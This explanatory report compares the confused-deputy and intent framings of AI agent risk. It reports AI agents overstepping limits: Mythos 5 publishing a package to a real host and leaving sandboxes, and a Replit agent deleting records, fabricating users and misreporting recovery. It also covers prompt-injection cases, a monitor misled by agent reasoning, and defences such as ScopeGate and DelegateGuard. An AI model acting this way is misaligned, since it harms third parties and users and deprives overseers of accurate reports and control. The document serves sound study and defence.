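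A blunter correction did work. When the researchers inserted a line stating that the server was a live host on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. The model therefore avoided a target when told outright that it was real, but did not stop when the target was only probably real.

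This incident is hard to classify as either a mistake or misalignment. Mythos 5 did not know for certain that it was causing harm, but it had plenty of reason to think it might be. Someone who demolishes a building without checking whether it is empty may not want to hurt anybody, but we would not call the result an innocent mistake. Anthropic's word "recklessness" seems right for this, and it fits neither of the two definitions in *If we had a misalignment warning shot* very well.

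The model's response to authorization was just as unstable. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder came immediately before the harmful action, the model stopped in 90% of replays. With one turn of its own work in between, it stopped in 55%, and with three turns, in 40%. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two models. An investigator who tested the model only right after a reminder would have concluded that it respects limits once it is told what they are.

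There is some evidence that the momentum also affected the model's reasoning. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to the plan, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never did, even though it had since collected more evidence.

The model's answers were also hard to trust. When it admitted some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it said in 56% of cases that it was certain everything was simulated, and it stopped or scaled back in only 7%. Anthropic notes that when the model changed its answer this way, at least one of the two answers can't have been an honest report, but the company found no evidence that the model was aware of misleading anyone.

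Resampling also has limits. The researchers started most replays partway through a run, so the model may have been continuing a pattern already in the record. In the longer replays, another Claude model made up the responses from outside systems. Anthropic used language models to classify most of the results, and it trusts the comparisons between conditions more than the individual percentages.

### How often new models do the same

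Since the original incidents amounted to seven runs, Anthropic also built simulated versions of the situation and tested eight models in them. In the capture-the-flag version, the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. The researchers counted how often each model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person, planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system. A second set of tests used ordinary programming jobs that no model could finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in. Anthropic reports these rates:

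| Model | Severe harm in capture-the-flag runs | Attempts to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

An 82% rate supports the claim that the PyPI incident reflects a lasting tendency in Mythos 5 rather than one bad judgement. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better, although a rate of around 30% is still high for conduct this serious.

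The absolute figures probably overstate the danger in ordinary use. Another AI system ran each test and tried to bring out bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often a deployed agent faces an impossible task with unclear limits. Every model that caused severe harm had also expressed the belief, correctly, that something about the situation was fake. A model that behaves badly in a simulation it has recognised may be harmless elsewhere. The results are still worrying because Mythos 5 wrongly reached the same conclusion in its original run.

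Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but the older Sonnet 4.6 ranks higher in the company's own figures. In a separate test, a grader scored models from 1 to 10 for biased reasoning, with higher scores meaning more bias. Mythos 5 averaged about 4. Opus 4.6 was among the models that scored highest, yet it caused severe harm in only 21% of the capture-the-flag runs. The scenarios were different, so this is only suggestive, but biased reasoning alone doesn't seem to explain why Mythos 5 was so much worse. Anthropic didn't find a single root cause in Mythos 5's training, though it thinks that leaving out some alignment exercises probably contributed.

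### Whether the models hid anything

Anthropic found no sign that any of the models was pursuing a goal beyond its assigned task, coordinating with other agents, or trying to evade oversight. It also says Claude never tried to hide evidence of its actions. These findings are strong evidence against the more alarming versions of the intent frame, in which an agent has plans of its own and hides them.

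Mythos 5 searched for cryptocurrency and tried to use credentials for online payment services so that it could complete the exercise it had been given. It needed money for a phone number, the phone number to register an account, and the account to publish the package. In isolation, these actions would look suspicious, because gathering resources is one of the behaviours that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted.

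The evidence on concealment is more mixed than the evidence on separate goals. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary follow-up questions, but in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note that operators would not read. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with people, although the effect is not large. The model left the record of its actions intact, but it may not have been fully candid when asked about them.

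Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity, using a tool that produces a written description of that activity at a given moment. The researchers applied it to 234 actions for which Mythos 5 had explicitly called its environment simulated. In 44 of them, the description indicated that the environment was real. The tool can invent things, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

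The same model was much more clearly dishonest in a separate test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave several models a security challenge and deliberately left them connected to the internet. It found that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and an OpenAI model took the other two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 behaved this way in nine of its 43 runs.

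*Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes severe overreach and dishonesty, including fake identities and malicious code that the model submitted to a software project. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that a developer refused the code and that the institute that designed the test found no resulting harm. The institute told The Record that the activity showed signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviors", but that its own test design choices had partly enabled them.

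The diagnosis depends partly on whom the model deceived. An agent that thinks a stranger is a character in a game may use a fake identity to finish the exercise and see nothing wrong with it. Lying to its own operators about what it had done would be better evidence of a conflict with them. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August the institute was still unsure when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world. Without knowing that, an investigator can't tell how much of the deception Mythos 5 regarded as real.

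### What someone outside the company can establish

For an incident like the one at Meta, an outside investigator mostly needs records of who asked for what and who had permission. For the Claude incidents, the investigator also needs access to the model, because the useful evidence came from rerunning the model with different facts. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* adds that somebody must have saved the full message history and copies of the files involved. Even then, an exact replay may be impossible if the agent used live services, which will have changed.

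Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript with some details removed, so anyone can read the model's reasoning. But reading it could lead people to make the same error the company made in July. Anthropic later tested one of its monitoring systems, in which a language model reviews the record of an agent's work. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the record included Mythos 5's reasoning, and about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning. References to a simulation in the reasoning had led the monitor to conclude that the activity was allowed. Readers may do better if they look at the actions before the explanations.

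Agents may also tamper with the record. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded that the agents had been trying to understand how their test's scoring program worked, and found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed. An investigator who had only those transcripts could have inferred the wrong motive.

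METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation in depth. According to The Decoder, METR thinks the central questions should be what "motives" drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the four Claude incidents, with access to transcripts from outside the period in question and to employees, who may share confidential information. The first agreement runs for eight weeks.

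Outside reviewers often have much less to work with. METR's researchers relied entirely on Anthropic's August risk report when they assessed part of it in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. Still, reviewers who see only a company's own report can test the company's reasoning much better than the underlying facts.

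Companies with full access can also be unable to explain an incident. In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had weakened its safety monitoring and said it had no satisfying explanation. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. A model may represent a belief at one point in its text and not at another, so there may be no single answer to whether Mythos 5 "really" thought it was in a simulation.

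*If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests treating a motivation as a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many situations. Investigators can test such claims without settling what the model believed, and engineers can use them. For example, if Mythos 5 often ignores a reminder of its limits after three turns of its own work, its operators have good reason to enforce those limits outside the model.

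## Choosing the argument to put to engineers

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that presents each frame to a group of engineers and compares what they build. The available evidence consists of surveys of developers, experiments with security warnings, and the opinions of people who have tried to persuade their colleagues. It modestly favors the confused-deputy frame for getting one specific safeguard built. But some safeguards only make sense if the agent might cause harm without an outsider's help, and justifying those requires at least part of the argument about intent.

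### A bug that engineers recognise

The confused-deputy frame lets engineers treat agent risk as a kind of software flaw without taking a position on whether a model wants anything. Security specialists have known about the flaw since 1988, and a team can demonstrate it in its own product by planting text in a test copy and watching what the agent does.

In the SC Media commentary *After the identity fix*, Nik Kale makes the argument as a fellow engineer. He imagines a user who asks an agent to summarise a PDF. Hidden instructions in the file lead the agent to change a customer's email address to one the attacker controls, then trigger a password reset. Every credential is valid and every tool call passes its checks, but nobody asked for the change.

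Kale then asks teams to list every operation in which an agent can change something, and to find out whether the tool checks that the user requested the action or only that the agent may perform it. A manager could assign that task tomorrow. Someone who opens with the possibility that the agent has its own goals needs more steps to get to a task.

The frame also fits the way companies already handle flaws. Microsoft assigned a CVE number, which identifies an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, to a prompt injection in Copilot Studio. The security firm that coordinated the disclosure reportedly called this highly unusual for an agent platform. A CVE number ties a problem to a vendor and usually a patch, which makes it easy to add to a work queue. It may also make the problem look solved before it is. Kale points out that Microsoft's patch closed one route for stealing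 data but didn't fix the underlying weakness.

### The NCSC's warning about a familiar comparison

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by a technical director identified only as David C. He writes that many security professionals with experience of web applications assume the two problems are alike, and he considers the comparison dangerous.

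In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, for example, and a badly written site runs them. Developers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query, which keeps the site's command separate from the visitor's text so that the database never interprets the text as a command. Prompt injection looks like the same mistake. In David C's example, a recruiter's system uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may do so.

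A database treats commands and data differently, while a language model only predicts the next token, a small piece of text, from all the text so far. Developers can mark some of that text as data or train the model to give it less weight. This helps, but the distinction isn't built into the underlying technology.

Comparing prompt injection to SQL injection may well persuade an engineer that it is serious. The problem is that the engineer then looks for an equivalent of the parameterised query, and perhaps buys a product that claims to be one. David C warns readers about anything that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

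David C suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The word "inherently" matters because "confused deputy" alone could falsely suggest that the problem can be fixed. Hardy could fix his compiler by giving it a separate token for each file. David C argues that a language model remains confusable, so designers should reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it can do, mainly with ordinary software that constrains the agent's actions. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a bad place to use a language model.

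David C writes at one point that the risk "can't be mitigated", and elsewhere that there is a good chance nobody will ever mitigate it as thoroughly as SQL injection. The weaker claim is easier to defend, and it is strong enough for his purpose, because a team releasing an agent this year can't rely on a fix that nobody has found.

His warning makes the confused-deputy frame somewhat less appealing. Engineers still know where to put a check and can test it without understanding the model, but they can't expect to fix the problem permanently. The safeguards may also restrict agents more than they first appear to. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An agent that reads email from strangers would then have no access to privileged tools. Engineers should know before they agree to this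 rule that, according to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*, its author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

SQL injection is still a useful historical example. David C recalls that attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. The Record lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims. David C fears that companies are now building language models into most applications with as little protection. Engineers who remember those years will need little explanation.

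### What the intent frame can explain

A team can answer the confused-deputy argument by saying that its agent reads nothing from outsiders, but an agent can do serious damage without outside input. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) retells a Fortune story about an entrepreneur who was building a prototype with Replit's coding agent. He had written his key constraints in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and made up four thousand users to cover up the damage. When he asked whether he could recover the data, the agent falsely told him he couldn't.

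Huang's opinion essay explains the incident in terms of authorization. The user authorized a task, the agent decided on one operation at a time, and nothing checked whether the whole sequence was what he had meant to allow. This accounts well for the deletion but is less helpful with the fake users and the false answer, because people who hear about those want to know why the agent misled its own user.

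The intent frame addresses that question directly. It also explains why the harm could be much worse than a bad payment. An outsider who plants text has to guess what the agent can reach, but an agent working against its operators would already know their systems, could choose when to act, and might interfere with the people or software monitoring it. No incident has gone that far yet, but a company deciding how much access to give an agent has reason to consider the possibility.

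The frame's other strength is that it explains why a good test result may not be reassuring. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) reported that, in simulations, Claude misbehaved less when it stated it was in a test and more when it stated the situation was real. At that point, Anthropic had seen no such misbehaviour in real deployments.

A later result from the same company may mean more to engineers, because it doesn't depend on the model recognising a test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude on scenarios that closely resembled the company's tests for blackmail and sabotage. This reduced bad behaviour on those tests but didn't improve results on a separate set. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly in this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more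 often than the later Opus 4.5. Most programmers have seen code written just to pass its tests, so they can understand the problem without a theory of scheming.

Until 2026, the best-known examples for the intent frame came from simulations. Then agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations' systems with no attacker directing them. The simulated evidence also grew beyond the sabotage that Lynch and colleagues observed. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists case studies from the same project in which models assisted fraud and falsified labels for monitoring AI.

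The real incidents make it much easier to argue that a model's own choices can cause harm, but they are poor examples of a model with secret plans. Anthropic's revised diagnosis was recklessness and biased reasoning, and the company found no goal beyond the assigned task. Presenting Mythos 5 as a hostile agent will not persuade anyone who has read the investigation.

Blackmail is now a poor example too. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's summary of the training work, reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people in up to 96% of runs, but that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in that test. An engineer who looks this up may conclude that the problem has gone away. In the same summary, Anthropic acknowledges that its auditing can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose on its own to take catastrophic action. That admission is less vivid than the blackmail story but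 much more relevant to someone deciding whether to rely on tests.

### The case against talking about scheming

Some of the most careful criticism of intent language comes from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. Their paper *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Those projects produced striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee who saw a swan and signed "water bird". They collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs.

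Summerfield and colleagues make four criticisms of the scheming research: it relies on anecdotes, it often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, its theory is unclear, and researchers read too much into the results. In one well-known story, GPT-4 decided to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit and falsely told him it was blind. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. In a widely cited study of sandbagging, the researchers instructed the models to underperform, so the result may show only that models follow instructions.

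They also think that frightening cover stories make some results look worse than they are. Suppose researchers tell a model to recommend dessert A, then let it learn that dessert B is better. Nobody would worry if it wavered between them. But when the conflicting instructions are to finish a task at all costs and to shut down, people take the same wavering as evidence that the model resists being switched off.

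This comparison is fair to some experiments, but the evidence has improved since July 2025. Anthropic's replays of its 2026 incidents had the kind of controls Summerfield and colleagues wanted, and Summerfield's own institute has since seen agents act against real people. This makes it harder to argue that models misbehave only in stories researchers wrote to make them do so.

Summerfield and colleagues' objection to mental language has held up better. They compare a language model to an actor, whose willingness to play a gangster is little evidence of how he behaves offstage. Anthropic's withdrawn July account had a version of this problem, because it relied on what Claude said it believed. Summerfield and colleagues say they want more rigorous methods because they take the risk seriously.

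Someone making the intent case to engineers can avoid most of this dispute by describing behaviour. Engineers can plan around the fact that Mythos 5 often stopped heeding a reminder of its limits after a few turns. They would find it much harder to design around the claim that the model was determined to win.

### Whether stories about evil AI make AI worse

Gulf News reports that Anthropic links Claude's blackmail to internet text about evil AI. If Anthropic is right, talk of hostile AI may itself do harm. The company's published evidence for the link is suggestive but indirect.

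Kutasov and colleagues explain that most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools. They think that when the model acted as an agent in a tense scenario, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. In one sabotage test, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AI helped. A large set of them, combined with documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. But these stories could help even if stories about evil AI hadn't caused the problem. The researchers don't report the direct test, which would be to remove the evil-AI text and retrain the model.

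Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, on varying amounts of text about AI behaviour. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI notably increased misaligned behaviour, while adding documents about aligned AI cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them. This is good evidence that such text can affect a model's behaviour, though it doesn't show how much the internet's existing stories affect a much larger model.

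The Next Web (2026) suggests a mundane reading of Anthropic's explanation, in which the test matched a pattern the model had learned from stories about cornered AIs, and no real goals were involved. Sceptical engineers may like this reading. It does little to weaken the case for safeguards, because an agent with access to the company's email would send the threatening message whether a goal or a pattern produced it.

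The downside is also small for most people who have to make this argument. A design document that stays inside a company is unlikely to end up in training data. Public writing might, but a single article is a tiny part of that data. Both research teams reduced misalignment by adding training text about AI behaving well, so people can keep warning each other about bad behaviour while developers provide better examples.

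### What developers say moves them

*The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most relevant evidence on what engineers take seriously. The researchers interviewed 35 IBM developers, all from different product teams, who had worked on the risks of agents they were building. Each developer ranked five risks to their own product and explained the order.

The developers prioritized threats to the product. Fourteen of them talked about how well the agent would do its task, 13 about whether people would adopt it, and 12 about failures after release. One put off dealing with the risk that agents would exploit users' trust because it was "much longer along the road map". A fake invoice that sends money to a thief is a failure after release. Most product teams would probably rank that risk above an agent that slowly undermines its operator's research, although Lee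 and colleagues didn't ask anyone to compare the two.

Persuading a developer that a risk is real may not be enough. Twenty-two of the 35 developers said that safeguards increased engineering costs, and 15 described limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or seemed outside their job. One developer's agent relied on a tool with a vulnerability that the team owning the tool didn't consider a priority. The confused-deputy frame makes it easier to identify an owner, since somebody runs the service that should do the checking. But the person making the case still has to find out who that is and whether they have time.

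David C. Lee and colleagues found that developers sometimes gave a risk higher priority when nobody fully understood how to fix it. One developer ranked leaks of company data highly for that reason. Admitting that prompt injection has no complete cure may therefore weaken the argument less than one would expect.

Frightening stories seem less useful. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked how often they approved an agent's actions without looking closely. Among those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often did this for at least one type of action, compared with 43% of those who knew of none.

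The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. The survey can't show that hearing about incidents makes anyone careless, but it suggests that telling developers about another incident is a weak way to make them careful. That counts against presenting either frame mostly through alarming examples.

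Wu and colleagues also found that 64% of the developers they surveyed were very or extremely concerned about agents having excessive permissions. When they asked what would persuade people to give agents more autonomy, more than half the answers called for agents that were bounded, observable or reversible. A proposal could therefore present a safeguard as something that lets the team delegate more, which neither frame does by itself.

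### Which safety arguments researchers like

Most of the evidence about the intent frame comes from researchers, who may not react as product engineers do. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates, 2022) describes a small pilot study, run with Collin Burns, in which about 28 machine-learning researchers read or watched eight introductions to AI safety. The participants most liked a series of posts by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt and least liked a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on AI that seeks power. They repeatedly complained about philosophical approaches, an emphasis on fear, and a lack of empirical evidence.

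The study is limited in what it can show. Everyone went through the material in a set order, and the researchers measured whether people liked, agreed with and learned from each text but did not follow what they did next. A commenter on the LessWrong version guessed that a typical researcher would read Steinhardt's posts and carry on with their career as before. That is only a guess, but it is a good reason not to assume that an argument people like will change what they do. The study also predates the 2026 incidents, which have since supplied some of the evidence participants wanted.

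The nearest thing to an experiment on the two frames is a survey by Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, which had 111 respondents, a response rate of about 10%. Field found that respondents fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence, the main argument behind the intent frame, at least fairly well, so an engineer may never have heard of it.

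Field also randomly assigned each participant one of four readings: a summary of alignment worries by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning about several technologies, a dramatic account of the near future, or a news article that avoided existential risk. None had a statistically significant effect on people's beliefs. Only 87 people got past the readings, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also didn't test the confused-deputy argument.

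Field suggests that sceptics may be unfamiliar with alignment research, because the least concerned respondents knew the least about it. But the causation could just as well run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read alignment research.

The answers from industry are more useful here, though they come from fewer than twenty people. On a scale from 1 to 5, industry respondents averaged 3.50 for agreement that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, compared with 2.57 for safety researchers. But they averaged only 1.86 for agreement that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, slightly lower than the safety researchers' score. If engineers elsewhere think similarly, many will doubt that AI systems will have goals of their own but still be quite willing to do safety work.

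### Whether it helps to offer a fix

Security research gives some support to presenting a danger together with a remedy. Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018), in *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, built warnings into an encryption library and tested them with 53 Python developers. Each warning identified the unsafe line, explained the risk and, where possible, proposed replacement code. Of the developers who saw the advice, 73% fixed their insecure code. But no group got a warning without a fix, so the experiment doesn't show how much the fix contributed.

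Zou, Le and colleagues (2024) did separate the two parts in *Nudging Users to Change Breached Passwords Using the Protection Motivation Theory*. They notified 1,386 people about real breaches that had exposed their passwords. Some read about the possible consequences, some got instructions for changing the password, some got both, and a control group got only a recommendation to change it. Those who read about the consequences were 1.48 times more likely than the control group to say they intended to act. Those who got both were 1.54 times more likely to say they had acted. The effects were small, and the three kinds of message did not differ significantly from each other. Zou and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which instructions alone worked as well as the combination, while the threat alone did not.

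These participants were consumers protecting their own accounts. Engineers are usually protecting their employer, and Zou and colleagues note that a threat to an organisation may not feel relevant to a particular employee. They cite a study in which warnings worked better once they were made personally relevant. This is another reason to identify who would be held responsible for a bad payment.

Demonstrations have less support than their popularity suggests. *Make notifications great again* (2017), a study of warnings about vulnerable systems, found no evidence that demonstrations did better than static messages, and few recipients engaged with the demonstration website. But those warnings came from strangers. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (Maass, Stöver and colleagues, 2021) lists mistrust and a perceived lack of importance among the problems that earlier campaigns had met.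 A colleague who shows the team its own agent approving a fake invoice should have less trouble getting attention.

### Making the case for a payment check

The person proposing the payment check could begin with the fake invoice, explain that the agent can't reliably recognise one, and ask the payments team to compare the account number and amount with an approved order before any money moves. They should add that the check limits what a successful injection can do but won't prevent the injection. The team would recognise the failure being described and have a specific task to do.

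If somebody later suggests removing the check for agents that read only internal records, a better answer than the fake invoice is that agents have exceeded their limits with no attacker involved, and that good behaviour in testing doesn't guarantee good behaviour in a new situation. The Replit deletion and the package that Mythos 5 published are better examples than the blackmail test because both affected real systems.

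## Design decisions that follow from confused authority

The payment check is an example of per-call authorization, in which software outside the model decides whether an agent may take a particular action with the exact values given. A team that accepts the confused-deputy argument has to make decisions about this kind of check first, because they come up as soon as the agent gets a tool that can do damage. If the agent hands work to other agents, the team also has to decide how much authority to pass along. If the agent reads text written by outsiders, the team has to decide how much that text may influence what happens next.

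### Checking each call

Allowing a model to request a tool doesn't settle whether any particular request is acceptable. An agent that can issue refunds may ask for a £20 refund to a customer or a £20,000 refund to a stranger. Both requests have the correct form, so software that checks only the form will let both through.

In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic published an audit of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. Mellafe Zuvic examined whether anything checks the values in a model's request before the tool runs, and refuses the request when in doubt. All three let developers limit which tools an agent can use, but none checked the values by default. LlamaIndex, for example, looks up the tool's name and runs it with whatever values the model supplied. Stripe's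 toolkit lets developers restrict which kinds of action an agent can take and what its key can access, but within those limits it passes along the model's choice of customer and amount.

The audit found unsafe defaults, but developers can add the missing check themselves, so it did not show that every product built on these toolkits is vulnerable. Mellafe Zuvic read public source code, tested no live service, and makes no claim about what Stripe's own servers check. Still, a team could easily assume that the toolkit performs the check and release an agent without one.

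Mellafe Zuvic also wrote ScopeGate, a program that sits between the model and its tools. Suppose a shop has an agent that can pay out the shop's takings. The shop's policy lists one verified bank account and sets a ceiling of £1,000 per payout. After reading a doctored email, the agent asks to send £900 to a different account. ScopeGate goes through these checks in order:

1. Scope. The policy has to cover the tool. It covers payouts, so the request continues. ScopeGate would refuse a tool that nobody had listed.
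2. Allowed values. The account has to be on the verified list. It isn't, so ScopeGate refuses and no money moves.
3. Money ceiling. If the account had been right, ScopeGate would have checked that the amount was an ordinary number between zero and £1,000.
4. Idempotency. The request needs a key, supplied by trusted software, that lets a payment service recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice. ScopeGate refuses if the key is missing.
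5. Default deny. ScopeGate allows the payout only if the request has passed every check, and it treats any error along the way as a refusal.

The doctored email can change the account number the model asks for, but it can't change the list, because the model can't write to the list. No language model takes part in the decision, and the model's reason for making the request doesn't affect it.

Small mistakes in such a program can matter a great deal. An early version of ScopeGate accepted "not a number", a special value for undefined results, as a payment amount. The code checked whether the amount was above the ceiling, which is never true for that value. The current version checks that the amount is a finite number within the permitted range.

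In Mellafe Zuvic's tests, none of 48 prepared attempts to get around ScopeGate succeeded. A language model then attacked it for 40 rounds, learning the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 of the model's unauthorized requests. Of the other 11 rounds, nine produced malformed requests and two produced harmless ones, which ScopeGate allowed. In another test, it allowed all ten legitimate requests.

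These numbers are small, and Mellafe Zuvic wrote both the program and the 48 attempts. The test of legitimate requests is especially weak evidence, because a checker that wrongly refused a quarter of such requests would still have about a 6% chance of approving all ten.

ScopeGate's bigger limitation is that it can only enforce the policy it has. An attacker might still use a fake email to get the agent to pay the right account the wrong amount, as long as the amount is below the ceiling. Many jobs also involve values that nobody could have listed in advance. In the example Nik Kale gave to fellow engineers, an agent changed a customer's email address because of instructions in a PDF. A customer's new address is never on the list, whether the customer or an attacker supplied it.

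Stricter checks can get in the way of ordinary work. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that cut the success rate of attacks from 98.3% to 7.7%, with a substantial part of the reduction coming from a sandbox. But the system also wrongly refused 11.1% of legitimate actions, a figure revised down from 20.4% after a case-by-case review. In a separate experiment with Claude Opus 5 that relied on the model's prompt instead, 29 of 30 harmless cases went ahead, but so did 53 of 59 attempts to get around the rules. The two experiments used different cases, so the comparison is only rough.

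In *AGENTCAP*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) handle unlisted values by checking where they came from. Their system issues a signed, short-lived token for each approved call, which is close to what Hardy wanted for his compiler. In their banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once. The agent can get one only if the recipient appears in the user's request or another source the policy trusts. A recipient who appears only in a document the agent retrieved doesn't qualify.

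They tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks and plants injections in the material they read. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 45.6% of the time without the system and 5.1% with it. For GPT-5.4, the rate fell from 33.2% to zero. Without attacks, the system lowered the share of tasks completed by 3.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 7.2 for GPT-5.4. These results probably make the system look somewhat better than it is, because Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao could see the benchmark's task descriptions when they wrote the policies and did not test attackers who adapt to the defence.

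Checking origins can also block actions the user wants. If a user says "pay the attached invoice", the supplier's account number may appear only in the invoice, so a rule that stops fraudulent payments by checking where the account number came from would stop this payment too.

### Delegation that can only narrow authority

When one agent gives part of its job to another, the developer's easiest option is to pass on all of the first agent's permissions. An agent that only has to format a document can then do everything the first agent could, and may keep that access after the task ends.

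Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, describe a program that prevents this. A grant of authority in DelegateGuard specifies who holds it, for what purpose, which kinds of data it covers, what the holder may do with them, where the data may go, and how many more times the holder may delegate. An agent can create a grant for another agent only if the new grant adds nothing:

- data(child) ⊆ data(parent)
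- operations(child) ⊆ operations(parent)
- destinations(child) ⊆ destinations(parent)
- depth(child) < depth(parent)

The child's purpose must also fall within the parent's. Depth is the number of further delegations allowed, and it must decrease with each one, so every chain eventually ends.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a confidential contract, and the agent asks a second one to format the summary. The second agent gets permission to transform the text and return it to the user. Somebody has planted an instruction in the contract to send its most sensitive clauses to an outside address. The second agent may well try to obey, but DelegateGuard blocks the transfer because the address isn't among the agent's permitted destinations. The agent can't get around this by creating a third agent, because it can't pass on a permission it doesn't have.

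If the user cancels the task, DelegateGuard also revokes every grant that descends from it. Agents often take jobs from a queue, so one may start work after the user has canceled. An ordinary list of allowed destinations would not stop that agent, because the destination is still on the list. Nor would it stop an agent from sending the wrong data to a permitted destination. In tests of these two problems, DelegateGuard blocked all ten unauthorized actions, while the list allowed them all.

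The models in these experiments were very easy to mislead. One small open model proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 of 45 attack scenarios, and another did so in 44. DelegateGuard blocked every proposal, but each attack asked for something the grant plainly didn't include, and Tran-Truong and colleagues point out that any correct implementation would have blocked it.

They also ran longer tasks in which agents talked to each other and could try again after a refusal. Data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked tasks without DelegateGuard and in nine with it, and the agents completed all the legitimate work. All nine leaks came from one kind of task, in which an agent had to post comments on a code change where outsiders could read them. The agent had permission to post there, and it posted details of a vulnerability that was supposed to be secret.

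Their Proposition 1 explains why DelegateGuard could not have prevented this. It covers any monitor that checks who is acting, the purpose, the labelled data involved, the operation, the destination and the chain of grants, but ignores the message's content and length. If such a monitor lets the agent send to a destination that outsiders can read, the agent can always send a secret there with the monitor's permission.

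The proof starts with a harmless message that the monitor allows. If the message's text is replaced with the secret and everything else stays the same, the monitor allows the new message too, because it bases its decision only on the parts that didn't change. The outsider then reads the secret.

"Everything else" includes the labels that identify the kind of data in the message. If trusted software attaches these labels and the agent can't remove them, the monitor can still block a secret whose label the grant doesn't cover. Labels would not have protected the code review, because the reviewing agent's grant covered the vulnerability details it needed to do its job. The customer's bill in Lampson's confinement problem had the same weakness.

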